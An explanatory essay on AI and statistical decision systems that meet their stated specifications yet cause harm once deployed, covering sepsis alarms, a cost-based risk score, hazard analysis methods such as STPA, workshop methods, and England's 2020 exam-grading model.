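# AI systems that meet their specifications and still do harm in use: the documented cases and the evaluations that foresaw them

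## How an AI system can meet its specification and still do harm

Hospitals, courts, police forces and schools use artificial intelligence to sort patients, score defendants, direct patrols and mark work. Before such a system goes into use, its developer or buyer normally tests it against a list of requirements, such as detecting a disease with a certain accuracy or answering within a certain number of seconds. Some systems pass these tests and still leave the institution that adopts them, or the people it serves, worse off. An alarm can be as accurate as its maker promised and still go off more often than nurses can handle. Engineers have had words for this gap for decades, but medicine uses one of them in nearly the opposite sense.

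### Verification and validation

A *specification* is the stated requirements that people test a system against, such as an accuracy level, a response time or a rule it must follow. *Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that a system that meets its specification also serves its intended purpose. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" (reprinted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*).

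In NASA's guidance for systems engineers, verification tests take place in a controlled environment, generally with engineers or technicians running them, while validation tests have typical users try the product in realistic conditions. Verification nearly always comes before validation, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Systems Engineering for ITS*, a guide for builders of traffic systems.

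Medical prediction models are sometimes never checked against their users' needs. A "validation study" of such a model usually measures its accuracy on new patients, which an engineer would call verification. Yet van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that hospitals generally write these models into their care protocols based on such studies.

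Why can a system pass verification and fail validation? The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson have a compact answer, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies to machine learning. Call the thing people want to be true in the world the requirement, R. Call what the machine must do the specification, S. Call the assumptions about the surroundings, which hold or fail whatever the machine does, D. The hope is then

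D, S ⊨ R

which reads: if the assumptions hold and the machine does what S demands, the requirement follows. Take a car that must not hit pedestrians. Its specification is to detect anyone crossing and to brake. On dry asphalt that is enough. On ice the car can detect and brake flawlessly and still hit someone, because D included grip. Verification tests S and leaves D alone.

A system's *deployment context* is the people, tasks, staffing, rules and payments around it once it is in use. For a system inside an institution, most of that context is other people. An eye-screening system that read good photographs accurately had trouble in Thai clinics, where nurses often could not take good photographs. Developers tend to know little about the deployment context. For *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) interviewed people who build and run machine-learning models in the financial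 industry and mapped their working practices. These centred on the model and its technical metrics, and included no way to describe the institutions and decision rules that the model fed into.

### An alarm in numbers

Suppose a hospital buys an alarm for a dangerous infection. The specification requires 90% sensitivity (the alarm sounds for 90% of infected patients) and 90% specificity (it stays silent for 90% of uninfected patients). Tests confirm both figures. The hospital then uses the alarm to monitor 1,000 patients, 2% of whom are infected.

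Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill, and the alarm sounds for 18 of them. It also sounds for 10% of the 980 who are not ill, or 98 patients. The alarm meets its specification exactly, yet 98 of the 116 alarms nurses receive are false. At ten minutes each, the 116 alarms take about 19 hours of nursing time.

The trouble comes from the 2%. Here is the same alarm with different shares of ill patients:

| Ill patients per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
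|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

A developer who tests the system on a dataset in which half the patients are ill will find that nine in ten alarms are correct, and can truthfully report this. The proportion of patients who are ill on a given ward is a fact about that ward, so it belongs in D.

Whether the 19 hours are a harm depends on what the nurses would otherwise have done with them. If they would have missed all 18 patients, the hospital spends about an hour of nursing time on each patient found, which is well worth it. If they would have caught 15 of the 18 anyway, each of the three extra patients takes more than six hours, while someone else on the ward waits. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

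Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The four health systems got 0.82 to 0.92, which closely matched the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the encounters the model flagged involved sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case arising in the next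 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but most alerts would still be false.

Calling this a harm would be premature, because Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths or other patient outcomes. All four health systems had also been running Epic's first version, which was worse on every measure, so the new alarm was probably an improvement for them.

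### Three routes to harm

Even a correct output can lead to *workflow disruption*, which is harm caused by creating, moving or delaying other people's work. For example, police may respond to a correct alert from a gunshot detector by sending a patrol car that another caller was waiting for.

*Displaced judgment* is harm that arises when a system causes people to defer to it, lose skill, or use their discretion differently. For example, a radiologist might miss a fracture she would have spotted alone, because the software did not mark it. *Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence. *Deskilling* is the loss of unaided ability after regular use of an aid.

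A *perverse incentive* is a reward that leads an institution to use a correct output in a way that defeats the system's purpose. A clinic that is paid for each diagnosis can use an accurate tool for finding diagnoses to bill for conditions it never treats.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) warned in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that evaluators can credit or blame a model for effects that come from workflow constraints, incentive structures or the way people interact with it. Their worked example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. Its managers want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether staff will rely on it until they lose critical skills, neither of which can be learned from an accuracy score for the ranking.

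When a model's prediction replaces judgment about whom to treat, it can cause harm and still pass accuracy checks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagined a medical centre that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves treatment for those with the longest expected survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

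Suppose, in an invented example, that a centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. In the slow group, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast group, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. If the centre treats everyone, 100 of the 200 survive. If it follows the model and stops treating the fast group, 80 survive. Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the groups has widened. A monitoring team that tracked only the AUC would report an improvement.

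Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved this more generally, for a simplified setting in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one and the model splits patients into two groups. In this setting, a substantial set of models do harm while their AUC holds steady or rises. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. The paper also proved that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it can stay calibrated only if acting on it changed nobody's outcome.

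### What counts as a case

Plenty of AI systems do harm for a duller reason, which is that they do not work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, started from a database of more than 800 reported incidents and narrowed it to 283 in which the technology itself had failed. One of their examples is Michigan's MIDAS system, which wrongly flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud. They complained that critics of AI too often take for granted that the product functions. It is a fair complaint, and anyone who wants to argue that a *working* system did harm has to show that it worked. A case therefore has to pass four tests:

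1. Somebody stated a specification.
2. There is evidence that the system met it.
3. People were worse off than they would have been otherwise.
4. The harm came by an identifiable route.

The comparison is usually the hardest part of showing harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as harming a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the policy it replaced. Evidence for this comparison is rare. Many studies have only a *process measure*, which records how work is done, such as minutes saved, errors in notes or the nineteen hours of alarms. An *outcome measure* records what happens to the people served, such as deaths from sepsis.

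Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of hospitals, fell short of its stated accuracy, so it is not an example of a system that met its specification and still did harm. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts on 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 7%, were ones that the model caught and doctors had not already treated in good time.

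In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh granted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use. By Epic's definition, the model may well have met its specification. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. Excluding this case still seems right, because a hospital that reads an accuracy figure for sepsis expects the model to predict sepsis that accurately, and at Michigan it did not.

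American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Whether the score met its specification is debatable, because its stated goal was to predict health needs but its makers had trained it to predict costs. It predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Yet at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally ill White patient, so an accurate forecast of spending understated Black patients' needs. In a simulation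 that removed the gap in health, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score is best treated as a borderline case. It met its specification if it was meant to predict cost, which was the industry's own yardstick. The Society of Actuaries had ranked ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the score failed if it was meant to predict need, and Raji and colleagues count it among the systems that do not work. Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison is also shaky, because they compared the score with better scores they could build rather than with how doctors had picked patients before any score existed.

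### Is every such harm just an incomplete specification?

A sceptic will say that all these harms come from badly written specifications. If an alarm system overwhelmed nurses with false alarms, the hospital should have specified a limit on them. On this view, verifying a system against a complete specification is enough to prevent such harm.

In Zave and Jackson's scheme, if a system meets its specification but fails its requirements, it follows almost by logic that either an assumption about the domain was false or the specification was too weak. With hindsight, a drafter can tighten the specification to suit. A ceiling of 30 false alarms per 1,000 patients, for example, would have required a specificity of about 97%. The manufacturer of the risk score reduced its bias this way. After reproducing the bias on 3.7 million patients, the manufacturer worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on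 a new target that combined health with cost, which removed 84% of the bias. Such gaps will keep appearing because drafters want things like health or fairness that nobody can measure directly, so they specify a measurable stand-in, as *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

Writing a complete specification is difficult without hindsight. To set a limit on false alarms, somebody must already know how many patients are ill, how long an alarm takes to answer, and what nurses stop doing in the meantime. Testers who work from the specification will not find a clause that is missing from it. Some missing clauses are not about the machine. For example, "Nurses still answer the alarm in its sixth month" is a claim about nurses, so it belongs in D. Assumptions in D can stop being true after the system goes live, however carefully someone wrote them down.

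The distinction matters when someone has to choose a method. At a systems engineering symposium, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) separated validating that the requirements represent what the customer needs from validating that the product meets those needs when representative operators use it in a representative environment. The sceptic's advice helps only with the first kind of validation, because it improves the requirements without involving operators.

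Old patient records are enough to verify the alarm's sensitivity and specificity. A *silent trial*, which runs the system on live cases while hiding its output from those who make the decisions, would reveal the 98 false alarms before they took up any nurse's time. It could not show whether nurses begin to ignore the alarm, because no nurse hears it. Finding that out requires observing nurses who do hear it. *Ethnography* does this through sustained observation of people at work, usually combined with interviews. A *field trial* is a planned test in the real place of use, with or without random assignment. A *staged rollout* extends the system to more people or places in steps, with the option to stop. To learn whether the radiotherapy model did harm, the medical centre had to compare survival under the new policy with survival under the old one, because no amount of accuracy testing could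 have shown this.

A sceptic could still reply that a good enough analyst would have thought of all this when drafting the specification. The sceptic may be right, but this is a claim about what people manage to foresee, and we can settle it by checking when they noticed the problems.

### Foreseen, caught early, found late

A harm is *foreseen* if somebody identified it before the system affected anyone. It is *caught early* if somebody identified it during a limited rollout, such as a pilot in two wards. It is *found late* if nobody identified it until after full deployment.

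These grades don't take into account what people could have known. Obermeyer and colleagues reported the harm from the risk score in October 2019, when the industry was already applying tools of this type to roughly 200 million Americans a year, so the harm was found late. Yet researchers had known for at least two decades that the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later presented a method that could identify cost as the wrong target from a sample of only 1,024 patients. Everything needed for a warning was available, but the industry kept ranking its products by how well they predicted cost.

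Buyers can also ignore a harm that was foreseen. A purchasing committee may understand the table of false alarms and still buy the alarm. The grade is still "foreseen", because the evaluation showed the problem and the mistake was in the later decision to buy. Organisations may also keep using a system after evidence of its problems is published. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model.

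## What reasoning before deployment can find: safety theory, hazard analysis and planning workshops

The sceptic's analyst, who thinks of every harm while drafting the specification, could draw on existing work. Engineers, psychologists and legal scholars have explained how a tool that works can do damage, in some cases decades before hospitals and courts bought machine-learning systems. Others have turned these explanations into procedures that a team can follow before anyone uses the tool.

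### Four explanations of harm without a malfunction

A car rental company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The region depends on car ferries, and a car on a ferry moves with its engine off. One day the device disabled the rental cars on the crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No component of the cars had failed (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). In Zave and Jackson's terms, the device met its specification, but the assumptions about its surroundings left out ferries.

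Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that traditional hazard analysis misses accidents in which every part works as specified, because it estimates how likely each part is to fail and combines the results. That works only if the parts behave the same together as they do alone. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* is any person, program or institution that directs something else, and it needs feedback to keep its information about what it directs accurate. In one accident, aircraft software that blocked reverse thrust in mid-air relied partly on wheel speed to detect a landing. The wheels skimmed over a very wet runway, so the software did not detect the landing and kept blocking reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end. Leveson's theory predicts harm wherever a controller has to act on wrong or missing information, even if every part has passed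 its own tests.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the work left for people once a computer runs an industrial plant, which is to watch the computer and take over when something goes wrong. People cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and a knowledge of the process that people gain only by running it. Operators also tend to have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual, even though automation has left them with less.

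The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the automation relied on skills that later operators would not have. A system could therefore do well in a trial with experienced staff and do harm years later, with no change to the software. Researchers have since reported a loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy. Bainbridge also described how harm could come sooner, citing a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

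In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it is meant to measure. This is now known as Campbell's law. A schools programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could measure ordinary teaching well when nobody was teaching to the score. His law predicts similar distortion in an AI system that finds diagnoses once payment depends on its output, and a pilot in which no money changes hands would not reveal this.

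*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) names five traps for computer scientists who try to make a model fair by working on the model alone. Three are moving a tool to a setting it does not suit, treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness, and assuming the answer must be a technology. The other two are directly relevant to tools that meet their specifications.

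The *framing trap* is to leave out the people who act on the output. American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. A developer might guarantee that the recommendations treat two racial groups equally, but judges do not follow them consistently. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each group. Judges detain all of those, plus 10% of the defendants the tool would release in one group and 30% in the other. They end up detaining 37 per 100 in the first group and 51 in the second, so the guarantee holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the court's decisions.

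A developer could try to fix this by measuring judges' habits and adding them to the model. That would fall into the *ripple effect trap*, which UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* defines as failing to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system it enters. Judges who see a score may stop asking questions they used to ask, so their earlier habits are a poor guide. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) traces such effects from software that recommends vacancies to job seekers. If the software shows some people fewer relevant jobs, they may ask caseworkers for explanations, caseworkers may have to spend time on complaints, and employers may hear from fewer qualified applicants. An accuracy test would cover only the recommendations, not these later effects.

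### A hazard analysis of the hospital alarm

Leveson's theory comes with a procedure, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), that analysts can begin before any software exists. The invented infection alarm, with its 1,000 patients and 116 alarms (98 of them false), can again serve as an example.

The analyst first asks everyone with a stake in the ward which losses they could not accept. One obvious answer is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm. The analyst then looks for *hazards*, states of the whole system that would lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. On this ward, the hazard is that a patient who needs urgent care does not get it in time. If the analyst had written "an infected patient" instead of "a patient who needs urgent care", the analysis would have excluded every other patient from the first step.

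Next comes the *control structure*, a map of who directs what and what feedback they get:

- Managers set the alarm's threshold and the number of nurses on each shift. They receive reports on the alarm's accuracy.
- The software alerts nurses. It receives patients' measurements.
- Nurses examine and treat patients. They receive the alerts and see the patients for themselves.

The analyst then asks when each action on the map would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four cases: the controller does not act, acts in the wrong situation, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.

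| Action | Unsafe if it does not happen when | Unsafe if it happens when | Unsafe timing | Unsafe duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts a nurse | the patient is infected | the patient is well and the nurse is giving someone urgent care | hours after the first signs | the alert stops before a nurse notices it |
| Nurse examines the flagged patient | the patient is infected | the patient is well and someone else needs urgent care | after the patient has deteriorated | the nurse leaves early to answer another alert |
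| Managers make the alarm less sensitive | false alerts are keeping nurses from urgent care | nurses would miss the infections without it | months after nurses first complain | does not apply |

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to *causal scenarios* that could explain it. Leveson and Thomas note that a controller may receive correct information but ignore it because they are busy with another task. A nurse might fail to examine an infected patient, for example, because she is answering one of the 98 false alarms. In another scenario, she has learned that about five alarms in six are false and assumes that this one is too. In a third, managers leave the threshold alone because their reports cover the alarm's accuracy but not how long nurses take to respond. Each scenario suggests a requirement that was missing from the original specification, such as a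 monthly report on response times.

If the analyst had stopped the map at the software, the scenarios would include a broken sensor, a late laboratory result and an alert lost on the network, but not a busy nurse, because the map would not include nurses. The analyst would probably miss false alarms too. STPA requires analysts to trace every unsafe action to a hazard, and an alert about a healthy patient endangers nobody until it takes a nurse away from another patient. A careful analyst might still catch the omission, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check for a missing hazard when an important action doesn't match any on the list.

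Analysts consider staff time when they write scenarios, the step of STPA that gives them the least guidance. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposed a more formal way to write them, partly because new practitioners may get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Even a complete set of scenarios would not show the hospital how bad the problem will be. STPA considers the worst case, so analysts would list "the nurse is busy" whether the ward gets five false alarms or five hundred.

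### Workshops for the people around the tool

An analyst who has never worked on a hospital ward may map its work incorrectly. Workshop methods address this by having the people who will use, manage and maintain a tool look for mismatches between it and their work. Some also cover whether to use a tool at all. The Situate AI Guidebook, for example, gives public agencies questions for leaders, frontline workers, developers and community advocates to discuss early on.

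Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, offer a list of what to look for. Their team spent more than 100 hours observing an English organisation as it introduced a tool to help prevent falls among older people, and held 53 interviews. They compared what they found with 22 longitudinal studies of other deployments, then refined the list in five workshops with 15 practitioners. It has eleven kinds of mismatch:

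| Stage of work | Challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | A hospital changes the sensitivity of a blood test that feeds the model |
| | Poor environmental conditions | Staff photograph patients' eyes in rooms that are too bright |
| | Data restrictions | A health programme cannot find people excluded by caste without recording caste |
| Interpreting output | Hidden predictors | Staff rely on visual cues that the model lacks |
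| | Mismatched objectives | Child welfare workers look for immediate danger, while the model predicts long-term risk |
| | Decision point disconnect | Nurses are too busy to print the tool's report for the doctor |
| Taking action | Insufficient causal information | Staff try to choose services from factors that only help prediction |
| | Value conflicts | Colleagues disagree about a clinician's right to dissent |
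| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | A sepsis tool replaces face-to-face conversations |
| | Limited understanding | Radiologists cannot tell why the tool disagrees with them |
| | Additional labour | Care workers have to collect and enter more data |

The researchers trace these mismatches to three processes. People far from the point of care may make the design decisions, as when managers choose a prediction target to save money in the long run. Technical limits may clash with the fluidity of care work. Or staff may improvise with the tool in ways its designers never planned.

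The list covers workflow disruption well, with two of the eleven challenges directly about it and others partly so. It covers displaced judgment and perverse incentives much less well. The descriptions that mention staff reliance on a tool describe staff relying on it too little or inconsistently. None mentions staff who trust it too much, lose their skills, or work for an institution that earns money from its output. A team that used only this list could miss the harms that Bainbridge and Campbell had predicted.

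The same researchers put the eleven challenges on printed cards, each with a definition, an example and questions. Participants place the cards on a chart by likelihood and severity, then plan countermeasures for the worst challenges. *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling* reports their field experiment testing the cards with twenty-six people in England, ten at a council's adult social services department and sixteen at a network of general practices.

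The social services staff got through all eleven cards in 105 minutes. A data analyst there had never thought about how many reports social workers already receive until a colleague mentioned it. The department's director left with a better understanding of the data sharing that a wider rollout would need, and two other participants later raised the countermeasures in separate meetings. The general practices had time for only three cards and no countermeasures. One participant from that site thought the exercise had just got everyone "riled up".

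Clinicians at the general practices were already using their tool, and they criticised it during the session. This surprised a colleague who was responsible for deploying it and had never met with them before. Their criticism was useful, but they were reporting problems rather than predicting them.

To learn whether practitioners valued the method, Reinmund and colleagues interviewed 11 of the 26 participants. Only two of the 11 came from the general practices, and neither was a frontline health professional. The researchers had no control group and did not follow the projects over time, so nobody knows whether the cards placed at "high" became real problems. The ratings were also unreliable, because some participants took severity to mean damage to the project and others took it to mean damage to the organisation's reputation. An earlier pilot had begun by asking participants to draw how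 staff used the tool in practice, which was the closest this method came to a control structure, but the researchers cut that step to save time.

### Checking the forecasts against later harm

A fair test of any of these methods would record its forecast before deployment, then compare it with what happened. I'll keep the scope narrow here: no such test appears to have been published for STPA or challenge cards applied to an AI system. Some laws now require an impact assessment before deployment, which could supply the written forecast. Dobbe and Wolters sorted the vulnerabilities of machine learning in use into eight dimensions and drew up guidelines for addressing them, but had not tested the guidelines in practice.

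Evaluations of STPA usually compare one list of hazards with another. Leveson and Thomas say that in all such comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more. Slides by HyungJun Kim report a similar result from the Japanese space agency, which tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft. A document from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, states that STPA can be more effective than traditional methods for hazards with systemic causes, and cites research independent of the method's developers. This is decent evidence that STPA produces longer lists, but comparing lists cannot show whether the extra items are dangers worth a hospital's attention.

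Kim also describes a forecast that people acted on. The US missile defence system had already gone through standard hazard analysis when two people spent three months applying STPA to it. They found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. Because the flaws were fixed before deployment, no one can know which of them would have caused harm.

Leveson and Thomas mention some comparisons in which only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. This is closer to a proper test, because not knowing about the accident protects against hindsight, and it is the most impressive claim in the method's favour. It is also hard to assess, because the handbook gives no details of these cases and Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates.

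Most other support for these theories is retrospective. The flaw in the anti-theft device is easy to see after hearing about the ferry. The eleven challenges fit past deployments well partly because Reinmund and colleagues derived them from past deployments, so only new deployments can test the list. This objection applies less to Bainbridge, who published long before most of the systems in question existed. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. However, the review used case studies to identify where the ironies persisted, and that method is more likely to find confirmations than exceptions.

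A harm should count as foreseen only if somebody named it for the system in question. A general prediction should not be enough, because every loss of skill since 1983 would then be graded "foreseen".

Almost every tool changes somebody's work, and almost every aid leaves somebody with less practice, so an analyst who predicted harm from all of them would be right about every documented failure. To judge a method of predicting harm, we also need to know how often it predicts harms that never occur, just as we need the 98 false alarms to judge the 18 true ones. We cannot learn this from studies that start from failures.

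Nuclear engineers have shown that forecasts about people at work can be tested. In an international study that the NRC summarised, analysts used several methods to predict how control-room crews would perform in simulated emergencies, and researchers compared the predictions with what crews did at the Halden reactor project's simulator. Such predictions can vary substantially with the method and the analyst, so they are worth testing. The study involved neither STPA nor AI, but a hospital could use the same design. Several teams would each analyse the infection alarm and write down what they expected nurses to do, and then nurses would work shifts on a simulated ward with the alarm running.

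## Official inquiries and incident records

In 2020, several people wrote down how they expected a new grading model to affect school pupils in England before it graded them. Members of Parliament questioned the officials responsible less than three weeks after the first results, so both the forecasts and the outcome are on the public record.

The grading model and the score that ranks patients for donated livers in the United Kingdom use ordinary statistics, not machine learning in the narrow sense, but like many AI systems they turn records about people into decisions about them. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, reviewed the grading in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) and treated the lessons as applying to machine learning too.

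### How England graded pupils who sat no exams

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's school exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had advised holding them with pupils spaced apart. The education secretary's specification was that Ofqual calculate grades instead and keep their distribution close to that of earlier years.

Teachers sent in the grade each pupil would most likely have got, and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The grades were generous. At A level, the exams that decide most university places, they would have raised the share of top grades (A*) from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. For most classes Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings and set their grades aside. Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes the calculation,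 which went roughly like this for an A-level class:

1. Take the grades that the school's pupils got in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Use national data to predict, from their earlier exam results, how those past pupils should have done and how this year's pupils should do.
3. Shift the school's past grades up or down by the difference.
4. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

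Suppose that 10% of a school's history pupils got an A or better over three years. National data predict 12% for those past pupils and 17% for this year's class, so the model adds five percentage points and allows 15%. In a class of 20, the top three get an A or better. The pupil ranked fourth gets a B at best, even if her teacher is certain she would have earned an A. Her own earlier results affect her grade only through their small effect on the class total.

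Ofqual's grading model met its specification. Ofqual had deliberately leaned towards generosity, and the share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points, more than in a typical year but far less than the teachers' grades would have produced. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Roger Taylor wrote that the approach failed to win public confidence even where it was "operating exactly as we had intended it to".

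Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, judged across that year's entry and past ones, the model put more weight on the teachers' grades, because three years of results from a handful of pupils predict almost nothing. Those grades were generous, so pupils in small classes did better than pupils in large ones. Small classes are common in private schools, special schools and hospital schools, and large state colleges were at a disadvantage. Taylor wrote that Ofqual had known about this and could not find a solution.

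### Who was worse off

The clearest losers were strong pupils at schools with weak results. If nobody at a school had got an A* in chemistry for three years, the model might award no A* this year either, unless the class had done much better in earlier exams than previous classes had. Ofqual estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades. Pupils at improving schools had a related complaint. In its consultation decisions, Ofqual (2020) had decided that the model would not reflect trends of improvement, because it thought doing so risked unfairness.

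Whether the model hurt poorer pupils as a group depends on the comparison. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), the chair said that, for grades of C and above, the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was 10.42% for pupils from lower socioeconomic groups and 8.34% for those from higher ones. Ofqual answered that the final grades were what mattered, and that differences between social groups had barely changed from previous years. Both can be true, since poorer pupils lost more relative to their teachers' grades but ended up about as far behind as they usually are. Taylor added that private schools would have had an even bigger advantage if Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades.

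It is also hard to say who was harmed, because nobody sat the exams. Taylor asked the committee to imagine 1,000 pupils who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day and get a B. The model also gave about 200 of them a B, but it picked them by rank and by their school's history. The totals match, but each of the 200 can fairly object that she never had the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Some of them would almost certainly have got the A, but almost none of them can prove that they were harmed.

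### What people knew before results day

Ofqual had tested eleven versions of the model by using them to predict the 2019 grades, which it already knew. The version it chose placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of the 55 A levels tested. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of human markers in a normal year. That is a reasonable defence, although a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

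The test had a more serious weakness. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by the marks they had actually got in the exam. The model was therefore working with a correct ranking, which is a large part of what an exam is for. In 2020 it had to work with rankings by teachers, some of whom would be wrong. In Zave and Jackson's terms, accurate ranking belonged to D, the assumptions about the surroundings, and the test took it for granted. The interim report names only one limitation of the substitution, which is that some pupils had tied marks. (The test also left out the special rules for small classes, which may have made the model look less accurate than it was in some subjects.)

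Statisticians outside Ofqual had worried about this assumption. The Royal Statistical Society (2020), the professional body for British statisticians, told MPs on 8 June that teachers' rankings were highly uncertain, particularly for pupils in the middle, and that a school's results vary from year to year, especially in subjects with few pupils. It asked for outside experts to review the method. A week before the A-level results, the society repeated these concerns in its *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020). It argued that Ofqual could have collected each pupil's coursework, mock exam and earlier results, which might have let it adjust grades pupil by pupil.

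In *COVID-19’s effects 2020 A-level grades for Matthews Arnold School in Oxford* (2020), Huy Duong, an IT consultant, looked up three years of A-level results at a fairly typical state school. In physics, the share of pupils with an A* was 33% in 2017, then 10%, then 16%, or 18% of all pupils over the three years. For a class of 19, 18% means three or four A*s, but if the class of 2020 was as good as the class of 2017, it deserved six. Duong compared the method to telling someone who tosses a coin four times that only two heads are allowed. A fair coin gives exactly two heads in only three out of eight such attempts. He concluded that no refinement of the model could be fair to individual pupils and also hold national grades steady.

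The adjustment for pupils' earlier results only partly addresses this argument. The interim report gives correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 between earlier results and A-level results. Squaring those figures shows that earlier results account for between a third and a half of the variation in pupils' A-level results, and exams would have revealed the rest.

A research centre at University College London warned MPs that reliance on past results could penalise high achievers in historically low-performing schools, according to *Halfon right*, an article from the higher education think tank HEPI. Ofqual already knew of this risk. Taylor told the committee that Ofqual officials had studied such anomalies throughout June, looking, for instance, for schools whose grades were not inflated but where one pupil stood far above the rest. Ofqual's lawyers advised that extra rules for these pupils would be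 arbitrary, so it relied on appeals after the results, and was exploring ways for exam boards to contact pupils who probably had a good case.

Duong and Ofqual both foresaw the harm to individual pupils through desk work alone, Duong using a table of old results and Ofqual using its own data.

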